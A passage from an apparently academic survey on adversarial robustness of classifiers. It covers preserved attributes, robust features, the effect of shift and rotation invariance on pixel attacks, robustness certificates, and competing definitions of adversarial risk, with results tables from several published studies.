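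A change to an input can preserve the true label, the classifier's prediction or a particular feature without preserving the others. The panda attack preserved the true label but changed the prediction. A classifier that is constant under all rotations gives a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label, although people read the upside-down 6 as a 9. Repainting a 30 km/h sign as an 80 km/h sign preserves its round shape but changes its true label.

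Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "invariance" in more than one sense. One of their examples, the shape of a road sign, is a preserved attribute. They also count a norm ball as an invariance if a defence keeps the classifier's label fixed inside it, but this is a model invariance.

As a relation, the norm ball is the set of pairs with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Unlike "has the same shape" or "has the same label", this relation is not transitive. If ε = 0.1, a pixel value of 0.3 is close enough to 0.4, and 0.4 is close enough to 0.5, but 0.3 is not close enough to 0.5. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ten such steps lead from an all-black image to an all-white one. A classifier that gave both members of every such pair the same label would have to give all images the same label, which is why a certificate covers the ball around one particular input. (The relation does become transitive if the attacker may repeat its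 steps without limit, as Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) assume in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*.)

For the same reason, an attribute that is constant on every norm ball is constant everywhere. But an attribute that varies can still be constant on each ball around an input that actually occurs, if inputs with different values of the attribute are far enough apart.

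Preserved attributes also keep perturbation sets from overlapping. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) allows the perturbation set to be any non-empty set of inputs, and considers pairs of natural inputs that the attacker can turn into the same altered input z. If the two have different true labels, no classifier can label both correctly under attack, because it returns only one label for z. The attacker cannot turn two inputs that differ in a preserved attribute into the same z, since z would need to have both values of that attribute. For example, an attacker who cannot change a sign's shape cannot turn a stop sign and a speed-limit sign into the same input.

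### From a preserved attribute to a robust feature

Let ρ now stand for a feature's actual usefulness on clean data, and γ for its actual usefulness under attack, which may be negative. Suppose that the attacker cannot change the attribute a, so that a(x′) = a(x) for every x′ in S(x). Let f be a feature computed from a alone, f(x) = h(a(x)). Then for every labelled input

min over x′ in S(x) of y · h(a(x′)) = y · h(a(x)) = y · f(x)

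Averaging both sides over the data gives γ = ρ, so the attack does not reduce the feature's usefulness. The attacker may leave x unchanged, so γ never exceeds ρ and no feature can do better than this.

The result gives a robust feature only if ρ is above zero, and an attribute that is impossible to change can still carry no information about the label. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from programs that detect malicious PDF files. A malicious PDF must contain certain objects for its embedded script to run, but harmless PDFs may contain the same objects, so their presence need not help to distinguish the two.

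The converse of the result is false. Because γ is an average, a feature can be robust even if the attacker can change it on every input. For example, an ℓ2 attack can change the linear feature on every input, but the feature remains robust because its usefulness falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. Even γ = ρ means only that, on almost every input, no allowed change pushes the feature further towards the wrong label. The attacker may still be able to change the feature in the other direction, though this would not help the attack.

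Some recent papers blur this distinction. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes robust features as ones that attacks do not manipulate and that stay correlated with the label. But its formula is the usual average, which the linear feature satisfies for any threshold up to 0.4, even though the attack manipulates that feature everywhere. Mouton and colleagues use wording closer to the formula, requiring only that a feature stay correlated with its class after the perturbation.

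γ also takes for granted that the true label survives the attack, because it compares the altered input with the original label y. Tramèr and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a small artificial task. Each input contains a number x₁, equal to 0.5 or −0.5, whose sign is the true label, and a number x₂, equal to 1 or −1. In a cleaned-up dataset, the sign of x₂ nearly always agrees with the label. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, but can never reverse the sign of x₂. The sign of x₂ is therefore a preserved attribute with γ = ρ, close to 1, and a classifier that relies on it will keep its answer when the right answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust.

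### Why a weaker attacker makes more features robust

Suppose a new constraint on the attacker shrinks S(x) for some inputs. The minimum over a subset is at least as large as the minimum over the full set, so γ can only rise or stay the same. ρ does not change, because it depends only on clean data. A constraint on the attacker can therefore turn a non-robust feature into a robust one without any change to the data or the classifier.

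For example, suppose there are two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and two features, shape and texture, that each equal +1 or −1. Shape matches the label on 90% of inputs in each class, and the attacker cannot change it. Its usefulness is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 both on clean data (ρ) and under attack (γ). Texture matches the label on 95% of inputs, so its ρ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the attacker can always make it disagree with the label, so its γ is −1. Texture is therefore non-robust, even though it is more useful than shape on clean data.

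Now suppose that the attacker cannot change texture on 80% of inputs, chosen independently of everything else. On those inputs texture keeps its average of 0.9, and on the remaining 20% the attacker makes it −1. So

γ = 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52

and texture has become a robust feature, although it is still not a preserved attribute. If the protected inputs were not an independent sample, γ could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60, depending on how many of the inputs with misleading texture were among them.

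| Share of inputs on which the attacker cannot change texture | γ of texture | γ of shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | −0.05 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.805 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Texture becomes robust once the share passes about 53%, and overtakes shape only at about 95%. A classifier that returns the texture has 95% accuracy on clean data in every row, but its accuracy under attack is 76% in the third row and 0% in the first. The clean data are identical in every row, so a developer could not determine which row applies from any amount of clean data.

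Chandrasekaran and colleagues make a similar argument about a task that Dimitris Tsipras and others designed to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The label y is again +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability p. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Because η is small, each of these features is a weak clue to y, but their average predicts y very well. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can move that average to the wrong side of zero. Tsipras and others proved that if p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has an accuracy of at most 19% under this attack.

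Chandrasekaran and colleagues then assume that the attacker cannot change k of the d weak features. The average of those k features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√k, so its sign matches y with probability Φ(η√k), where Φ is the same function as in the randomized smoothing formula. With η = 0.3 and d = 200, protecting 19 features is enough for 90% accuracy under attack, and protecting 100 is enough for 99.9%. The average of the protected features is therefore highly robust, although the weak features were non-robust before the restriction.

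They remark that this is still the same ℓ∞ attacker. The bound on each shift is the same, but the attacker can no longer shift k of the features, and the whole gain comes from that restriction. The theorem of Tsipras and others still holds for the original attacker.

### An assumption that training cannot make true

Training determines which features a classifier uses. Adversarial training against the attacker in the first row of the table above would make a network use shape instead of texture, much as it made Elimadi's toy networks drop the features that the attack could overwhelm. It would not change any entry in the table, because whether someone can repaint a sign or rewrite a file depends on that person's means and aims. A developer who misjudges these will compute the wrong γ.

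Tong and colleagues' PDF study shows how such an assumption can be justified. Its "conserved features" are those an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware. Someone who only wanted the detector to make mistakes would not need the malware to work, so whether these features are conserved depends on the attacker's goal.

Tong and colleagues tried to identify these features from statistics on past files. They used sparse regularization, which trains a classifier to use as few features as possible, but it failed to recover them. The features that best predict malice often reflect malware writers' laziness. For instance, malware writers may not bother to fill in a PDF's author field, but they could do so at any time. In the terms used here, the author field has a high ρ and a low γ, and telling it apart from a conserved feature requires knowledge of how PDF malware works.

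The choice of perturbation set strongly affected robustness in these tests. One detector, SL2013, checks a PDF for 6,087 structural paths, which are routes from the document's root to an object inside it. EvadeML, an attack program, inserts, deletes and swaps objects, then verifies that the malware still works. SL2013 withstood its attacks on only 16 of 100 malicious files. Retraining against EvadeML raised this to 96, while retraining against a simulated attacker, which could flip any feature but was penalized for each flip, raised it only to 62. The simulation was unrealistic because it penalized large insertions that do no harm to the malware and allowed small deletions that would break it. Forbidding the simulated attacker to change the conserved features substantially narrowed the gap.

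The assumption can also fail between the object and the classifier. PDF software accepts names written as hexadecimal codes, so an attacker can write "/JavaScript" as a string of numbers. The script still runs, but a detector that searches for the plain word no longer finds it. The file has kept the attribute, while the feature that the detector computes from the file has changed. The proof that γ = ρ needs the feature to stay constant, and a constant property of the object is not enough. (Tong and colleagues' hardened detectors nevertheless held up against attacks that defeat conserved features, so in their case a broken assumption was not fatal.)

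Images have the same problem. Stickers do not change a stop sign's shape, but they may change what a network infers about the shape from the pixels, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a laser scanner to read the shape of road signs. For CIFAR-10, they used "living or non-living" as the invariance and, with no second sensor, adversarially trained a network to tell the two apart. It correctly classified 96.6% of clean images and 84.3% of attacked ones. A small perturbation does not turn a frog into a truck, but the attack changed the network's answer on roughly one image in eight.

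Other constraints apply to the altered input alone. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write them as g(x′) ≤ b. Examples are limits on the debt-to-income ratio in a loan application and the physical relationships between sensor readings in an industrial plant. "Satisfies the constraint" is then a preserved attribute, but it is useless as a feature because every legitimate input has it. The constraint helps only by shrinking S(x), and it may not shrink it enough. Nishad and colleagues' attack produces inputs that satisfy such constraints, and its success rate was still 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

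Some industrial plants run a separate check that raises an alarm when sensor readings contradict physics. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must then keep the readings consistent with physics. So a defender can sometimes make an assumption about the attacker true by adding a check or a sensor, or by locking a field, but not by adjusting the classifier's parameters.

### A robust classifier that is too hard to find

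Training may be unable to find a robust feature even when a preserved attribute guarantees that one exists. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) proves this with a task built from a pseudorandom function and an error-correcting code. A pseudorandom function F takes a secret key k and a string of bits x, and returns one bit. Anyone with the key can compute F(k, x) quickly, but the outputs are indistinguishable from coin flips to anyone without it. An error-correcting code stores a message with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover it after someone flips some of the bits.

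To build the task, they choose a key at random and keep it secret. Each input then consists of

- its label, 0 or 1, as the first bit
- m further bits that encode a random string x together with one more bit, which is F(k, x) if the label is 0 and the opposite of F(k, x) if the label is 1.

The task is trivial on clean data because a classifier can return the first bit. As a ±1 feature, this bit has ρ = 1. An attacker who can flip one input bit can always flip this one, so the feature has γ = −1.

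A robust classifier also exists, which ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, and compares the extra bit with F(k, x). The code tolerates m/8 flipped bits, so an attacker limited to that many flips cannot change the decoded message. The message is therefore a preserved attribute, which is proved here rather than assumed, and the feature computed from it has γ = ρ = 1.

But computing that feature requires the key. If the attacker sets the first bit of every input to 0, the classifier has to predict F(k, x) for strings x it has never seen. By the definition of a pseudorandom function, no learning algorithm that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can do this noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography needs at least this assumption.

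Degwekar and colleagues also give a harder version of the task, in which they replace F with a function that no efficient program can compute. Robust classifiers for this task exist in principle, but all of them are too slow to run.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that the difficulty disappears if the attacker cannot change the first bit. This assumption can be written as a relation requiring x and x′ to agree in that bit. The bit then becomes a preserved attribute, its γ rises from −1 to 1, and any learner can find it. They correctly present this as a case in which an invariance makes robust learning easy. Predicting F(k, x) is as hard as before, but the assumption removes the one attack that made the prediction necessary. If the assumption is false, the new classifier is wrong on every input whose first bit the attacker flips, however large m is.

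Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, the task can be used to build one-way functions and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification yielded cryptography, so they suggest, optimistically, that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be found efficiently once someone discovers the right algorithm. Their theorem does not quite support this, as they partly concede, because it covers only tasks in which a single efficient attack defeats every classifier that can be learned efficiently. If each classifier needed its own attack, robust learning could be hard without yielding any cryptography.

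## Does making a model invariant make it rely on robust features?

Training can miss a robust feature even when one exists, so developers look for ways to steer it, one of which is to build in what they know about the task. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted by three pixels or rotated by ten degrees. Small shifts and rotations are therefore task invariances, and a developer can try to make them model invariances too. People recognise objects despite such changes, and tiny pixel changes don't fool them either, presumably because they use robust features. A network that is invariant to small shifts and rotations might have to rely on those features too.

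Accuracy under attack is a fair test of this idea. With two equally common labels, a classifier's answer is itself a feature that equals +1 or −1. The worst case of y · f(x′) is +1 on inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, and −1 on all others. For this feature, then,

γ = 2 × robust accuracy − 1

If invariance pushes a network towards features that survive pixel changes, its robust accuracy should rise.

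Making a model invariant may not make it rely more on robust features, because a developer can add an invariance without changing the features the model uses. *Lost in Translation* (2024) describes a method that scores every crop of a photograph with a fixed function and passes only the highest-scoring crop to an existing classifier. If the camera moves slightly, the same crop should still score highest, so the classifier receives nearly the same pixels. This makes the classifier robust to realistic shifts without retraining, but it still uses whatever faint patterns it used before.

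### Averaging over crops and rotations

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, tested whether training for invariance does more. They applied one network to several overlapping crops of each image, nine for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10, and averaged its outputs. They trained this network with and without adversarial training, and compared it with a standard network that takes the whole image as input. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST and eight grey levels on CIFAR-10.

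| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, whole image | 98.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary, averaged over crops | 99.3% | 0.5% | 95.6% | 13.0% |
| Adversarial, whole image | 98.4% | 93.2% | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial, averaged over crops | 99.2% | 95.7% | 87.9% | 54.4% |

Averaging over crops gave almost no robustness by itself. The 13.0% looks like an exception, but a similar iterative attack cut it to 0.0%.

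Combined with adversarial training, the crops helped a little, and the reason lies in the attack used during training. In the last row of the table, the simulated attacker looks for one perturbation that raises the total loss over all crops. When Yao and colleagues attacked each crop separately in training but still averaged over crops at test time, accuracy under attack on MNIST was 93.4%, about the same as for the standard network. They suspect that attacks on single crops pull the parameters in contradictory directions. They conclude that constraining a model to be invariant through data augmentation doesn't improve robustness. (Tramèr and colleagues are more hopeful about augmentation, which they think may help against both pixel attacks and excessive invariance.)

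Most of the CIFAR-10 gain seems to come from the network itself, because each crop alone still gave 52.6% to 54.1% accuracy under attack. Small rotations worked about as well as crops. Nine rotations of up to 4 degrees gave 96.1% on MNIST, and eight gave 53.8% on CIFAR-10, but rotations of up to 30 degrees had little effect on CIFAR-10. Nine zoomed copies gave only 93.6% on MNIST.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The standard adversarially trained network scores 49.7% on CIFAR-10 in one of the paper's comparisons and about 47.4% in others. A longer attack, with 20 steps instead of 7, lowered the new network's score from 54.4% to 50.3%. Yao and colleagues checked that the network's robustness didn't come merely from making its gradients less useful to an attacker. The network was also more robust than the standard one against an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

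### A white dot and a black dot

Invariance can also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two grey images of d pixels each, one with a single white dot and the other with a single black dot. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. The shifts are circular, so pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.

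A linear classifier compares a weighted sum w·x with a threshold. Without any invariance, the best boundary lies halfway between the two images. They are an ℓ2 distance of 2 apart, so an attacker has to move either image by 1 to reach the boundary.

Now require the classifier to give all shifts of an image the same label. Over all d shifts, every pixel value meets every weight once, so the average of w·x is

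(sum of the weights) × (sum of the pixel values) / d

If all shifts of the white-dot image lie on one side of the boundary, so does their average, and the same holds for the black-dot image. Each average depends only on the image's total brightness, so a shift-invariant linear classifier can separate two images only if their total brightness differs. Here the totals are 1 and −1. An attacker can bring the white-dot image's total brightness to zero by darkening every pixel by 1/d, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1/√d. For a 28 × 28 image this is 0.036, about a twenty-eighth of the distance needed before.

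Shift invariance causes only part of this collapse. A non-linear classifier could add the image's largest and smallest pixel values and return the sign of the sum. This rule is also shift-invariant, but an attacker has to move the image a distance of about 0.71 to defeat it, for example by lowering the white dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5. No shift-invariant classifier can do better, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are only √2 apart. Invariance therefore lowers the attainable radius from 1 to 0.71. The rest of the fall, to 0.036, comes from relying on total brightness when a robust feature was available.

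Trained convolutional networks rely on total brightness. These networks slide small filters across the image, and are shift-invariant if they average each filter's responses over all positions. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer network of this kind, trained on the two images, learns a linear boundary that depends only on total brightness. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for each pixel, keeps the boundary halfway between the images. Real networks of finite width behaved the same way.

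Their cleanest experiment with real data used MNIST and a network with 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, every filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Adding more circular padding lets the filters slide further. As the padding increased, the share of predictions that stayed the same under a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and the more shift-invariant networks were less accurate under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

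On ImageNet, the older network AlexNet kept its prediction under shifts 78% of the time, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks. It was also more robust to attack than they were. Vision transformers were likewise less shift-invariant and more robust than comparable ResNets. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the padding experiment because the networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance.

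In tests on artificial data, shift invariance made networks less robust for one kind of signal and more robust for another. Each class was a set of signals at right angles to each other, with 2,000 values per signal. When the signals were random, shifting them produced new directions that filled the whole space. With 50 signals per class, an attacker had to move an input by 0.113 on average to fool a fully connected network but only by 0.033 to fool a shift-invariant one. When the signals were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even ones in the other, the distances were 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the shift-invariant one. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new directions. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies take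 up more dimensions and bring the classes closer together.

### Random rotations against pixel attacks

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) measured the conflict for rotations. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then tested it separately under ℓ∞ attacks of up to eight grey levels per pixel and under random rotations of up to 180 degrees.

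| Training | Clean | Attacked | Randomly rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.05% | 34.0% |
| With random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, with random rotations | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| With rotations first, then gradually harder attacks and rotations | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adversarial training alone hardly changed accuracy on rotated images, which was already poor. The fourth row shows the conflict between adversarial training and rotation training, since a network trained on both at once does worse at each than a network trained for only one. Training for them one after the other doesn't help either. Rotation training after adversarial training brought accuracy under attack back to 0.0%, and the reverse order brought accuracy on rotated images back to 33.2%.

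Part of this conflict comes from the training procedure. In the last row, Kamath and colleagues increased the range of rotations and the size of the attack each time they lowered the learning rate, and the network improved on all three measures. It still fell well short of the specialized networks. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) similarly reports that the best networks trained against both pixel and spatial attacks fell short of specialized networks in all but one of the settings tested.

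An ℓ∞ attack of eight grey levels is too strong to show any difference between the first two rows. With smaller attacks, Kamath and colleagues found that both ordinary convolutional networks and rotation-equivariant ones became steadily less robust as the range of rotations in training widened. A layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. For example, rotating the picture also rotates the layer's map of where each pattern appears.

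They also proved a trade-off by adapting the artificial task of Tsipras and others, in which one strong feature matches the label with probability p and many weak features are easy to attack. In their version, a rotation rearranges the weak features, so accuracy on rotated inputs is a separate goal. If accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, accuracy on rotated inputs is at most ηp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, this bound is below 100% only when accuracy under attack exceeds about 95%, so the theorem can't explain the results of networks with 45% accuracy under attack.

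"Spatial robustness" also covers more than rotations. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish attacks that rotate or shift the whole image from flow attacks, which displace each pixel separately by a small amount. They trained networks against PGD attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs. As the number of PGD steps used in training increased, robustness to flow attacks rose steadily, while robustness to rotations and shifts tended to fall.

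They explain this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. Networks trained against PGD or flow attacks responded mainly to pixels around an object's outline. Those trained against rotations and shifts responded to pixels across much of the image and relied less on shape. If outlines are the robust features that people use, training for rotation invariance moved these networks away from them. Saliency maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses, but they give more direct evidence about features than accuracy does.

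### Spatial robustness and accuracy rising together

Results are better against an attacker who can only rotate and shift images. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between a network's outputs for an image and for a transformed copy. They drew ten random transformations per image and used the most damaging one. They then tested the network on 775 combinations of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels for every image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. SVHN, in the table, is a set of photographed house numbers.

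| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst case | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |

On SVHN, clean accuracy rose along with spatial robustness. Yang and colleagues explain this by group structure. Suppose the inputs fall into separate sets, each containing the transformed versions of one image, and the label does not depend on the version. Then the best prediction for one member of a set is the best for all, and a classifier loses no accuracy by being invariant. If every version also occurs in the data, any classifier that is optimal on clean data must already be invariant. The argument does not apply to norm balls, because they can overlap without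 being equal.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and rotations of up to 30 degrees don't quite fit it, since two 20-degree rotations make one of 40 degrees, which exceeds the limit. It still suggests why the datasets differ. House numbers are naturally tilted at various angles, so learning to ignore the tilt helps on clean SVHN images too. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Yang and colleagues also tested a network with built-in equivariance to quarter turns. Its accuracy was 93.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images but 16.9% in the worst case, because it is not equivariant to smaller turns, such as one of ten degrees. Training it with random rotations raised its worst-case accuracy to 71.6%, still below that of an ordinary network trained with the penalty.

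### Equivariant networks without adversarial training

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for built-in symmetry in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. They trained convolutional networks with equivariant layers on clean images only. One design combines the outputs of an ordinary branch, a branch equivariant to quarter turns and a branch that handles changes of scale. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, this design's accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.01 was 29.6%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary network. With ε = 0.04, the figures were 6.0% and less than 1%.

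A ten-layer network made only of rotation-equivariant layers did far better on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to that of an adversarially trained ordinary network.

| PGD attack on CIFAR-10 | Equivariant, no adversarial training | Ordinary, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| ε = 0.03 | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| ε = 0.05 | 37.8% | 42.1% |

These numbers are surprising. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 is nearly eight grey levels, and Kamath and colleagues' ordinarily trained network kept only 0.05% accuracy at that ε. Other results in the same paper suggest that equivariance is an unlikely cause. Two further designs with equivariant layers gave almost no protection against PGD at larger ε. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and similar damage, the three-branch network averaged 3.0% accuracy under attack with ε = 0.01, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary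 network, although a version without the scale branch reached 13.6%.

Wang and colleagues argue that equivariance smooths the network's gradients. They prove that the gradient of the gap between two labels' scores has the same length at every rotated version of an image, but that length can still be large at all four quarter turns. They also say that equivariance suppresses sensitivity along an orbit, but that perturbations leading off the orbit remain dangerous. An image's orbit under quarter turns is four separate images, so every small pixel perturbation leads off it.

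They also say that equivariance improves certified bounds, which they express as CLEVER scores. For each rival label, CLEVER divides the gap between the predicted label's score and the rival's by the steepest slope of that gap near the input, then takes the smallest result. Lipschitz certificates work in much the same way, but CLEVER estimates the slope from gradients at sampled points. If the gap is 2 and the true steepest slope is 10, the guaranteed radius is 0.2. If the slope estimated from the samples is only 4, CLEVER gives 0.5, and an attack at a distance of 0.3 may succeed. A CLEVER score is therefore not a certificate, and a higher score does not prove that a model is more robust.

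### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the attacker. In the example with the dots, a circular shift never changes total brightness, so total brightness is a preserved attribute with γ = ρ against an attacker who can only shift the image. An attacker who can change pixels, however, can reverse it with a perturbation too faint to see. Training for shift invariance favours features that survive shifts, but these may not survive pixel changes. Yang and colleagues' gains against rotations are therefore compatible with Kamath and colleagues' losses against pixel attacks.

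Kamath and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Yao and colleagues', since both groups combined rotations with adversarial training and tested against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The most likely reason for the difference is the range of rotations. Clean accuracy barely changed with rotations of up to 4 degrees but fell from 80% to 55% with rotations of up to 180 degrees, which suggests that the network was struggling to learn the task at all. Yao and colleagues' weak results at 30 degrees fit this explanation. Yao and colleagues also trained against perturbations that had to work on all the transformed copies at once, while Kamath and colleagues attacked one randomly rotated image at a time.

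The effect of invariance also depends on the architecture and the data. A convolutional network that averages over positions can rely on total brightness, but nothing about a fully connected network particularly favours that feature. Invariance brings the classes closer together for some data and not for others, as the random signals and the waves showed.

None of this explains how Wang and colleagues' network could match adversarial training. They attacked it only with PGD and a single-step gradient method, both of which can fail on a fragile network if its gradients are uninformative. Gradient-free attacks, like those Yao and colleagues ran on their own model, would help show whether the network is really robust.

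## What does each notion of robustness guarantee?

Failed attacks alone don't prove that Wang and colleagues' equivariant network is robust. Robust features, certificates, Lipschitz bounds and exact invariances all give guarantees that hold for every allowed change to an input. These guarantees differ in which inputs they cover and in what the classifier's output has to match.

### Which inputs each notion covers

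Let h(x) be the classifier's label for x, c(x) the oracle's label for x, and F(x) the classifier's list of scores.

| Notion | Condition | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-robustly useful feature f | E[ min over x′ in S(x) of y · f(x′) ] ≥ γ | The worst altered version of each input, averaged over the data | Which inputs are safe |
| Certificate at x | h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in S(x) | All altered versions of one input | Whether h(x) is the right label |
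| Global Lipschitz bound | ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ | All pairs of inputs | Whether the gap between scores is large enough at a given input |
| Exact model invariance | h(g(x)) = h(x) for every x and every transformation g in the group | The whole orbit of every input | Changes that lead off the orbit, and whether the true label is constant on it |
| Agreement with the oracle under attack | h(x′) = c(x′) for every x′ in S(x) | All altered versions of one input | How to check it without the oracle's label for every altered version |

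The Lipschitz bound limits how much the scores of any two inputs can differ, relative to the distance between the inputs. But two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can have almost the same scores and still get different labels. A classifier that gave the same label to any two inputs within ε of each other would usually have to be constant, as the chain of small steps from a black image to a white one showed.

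Letting the classifier abstain solves this problem. Brau and colleagues describe a design called GloRo, which adds an "abstain" option to a network with a known Lipschitz constant. The option's score is the second-highest class score plus √2 · Lε, so the network returns a label only when that label has a certificate of radius ε. Any two inputs within ε of each other then get the same label, unless the network abstains on at least one.

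Exact invariance covers only one kind of change, but those changes can be very large. For example, a photograph and a copy rotated by 90 degrees may be far apart in pixel distance.

### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, but researchers disagree about what counts as success. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare the classifier's answer with. An attack on x succeeds if S(x) contains an x′ with

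- h(x′) ≠ h(x), under the prediction-change definition
- h(x′) ≠ c(x), under the corrupted-instance definition
- h(x′) ≠ c(x′), under the error-region definition.

A certificate at x rules out a prediction change. Robust accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance risk, which compares the prediction on the altered input with the original label. γ also uses the original label, so it belongs with that definition. Only the error-region definition compares the prediction with the altered input's own true label.

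The three notions of robustness can conflict on a single input. Suppose an input has two bits and its true label is 1 only if both bits are 1. The attacker starts from (1, 1) and may flip one bit to reach (0, 1) or (1, 0), which both have the true label 0.

| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
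| Always returns 1 | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
| Always returns 0 | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

Every two columns differ in at least one row. The perfect classifier counts as vulnerable under the first two definitions, while the one that always returns 1 counts as robust. (In the last row the attacker does not even have to flip a bit, because the classifier is already wrong on the original input.)

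The first two definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original input, and the last two agree if no allowed change alters the true label. Imperceptible changes to an image roughly meet this second condition. However, no simple distance matches the oracle's judgement, so the radius of a norm ball is not enough to determine whether the true label stays the same throughout the ball.

The choice of definition can greatly change the measured robustness. Suppose each input consists of 100 random bits, and the true label is 1 only if 20 particular bits are all 1. Only about one input in a million has this label. The learning algorithm FIND-S starts by requiring every bit to be 1 and drops a requirement only when a positive example violates it. Its training data will probably contain no positive examples, so it will keep all 100 requirements. An attacker who wants to change its prediction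 must turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. But setting only the 20 relevant bits to 1, with about 10 flips, changes the true label while the classifier still returns 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for rules of this kind, prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness grow with the number of bits in the learned rule, while error-region robustness grows with the number in the learned or the true rule, whichever is smaller.

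*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the true rule has the worst possible corrupted-instance risk. If the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, flipping any bit changes the label, so an attack succeeds on every input even against a perfect classifier. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers an attacker who can turn any input into any other. Minimizing corrupted-instance risk then produces a constant classifier, while minimizing error-region risk produces the true rule.

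Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition, but it is much harder to satisfy. Suppose the label equals either the first bit of the input or the second, and these two bits always agree in the data. A learner cannot tell which rule is true from any number of examples, but flipping either bit makes the rules disagree. If each rule is equally likely to be true, every learner has an expected error-region risk of at least one half.

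Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to any set of two or more possible rules, unless the set is just two rules that disagree on every input. No learner can achieve low error-region risk for every data distribution from a polynomial number of examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. This is because clean data do not contain enough information to determine the labels of altered inputs.

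Small errors on clean data also matter more under this definition. Diochnos and colleagues consider random strings of n bits and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. An attacker can move half of all inputs into the region where the classifier is wrong by flipping about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits when n = 10,000. They note that such results do not cover the distributions that produce images or speech.

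### From γ to robust accuracy

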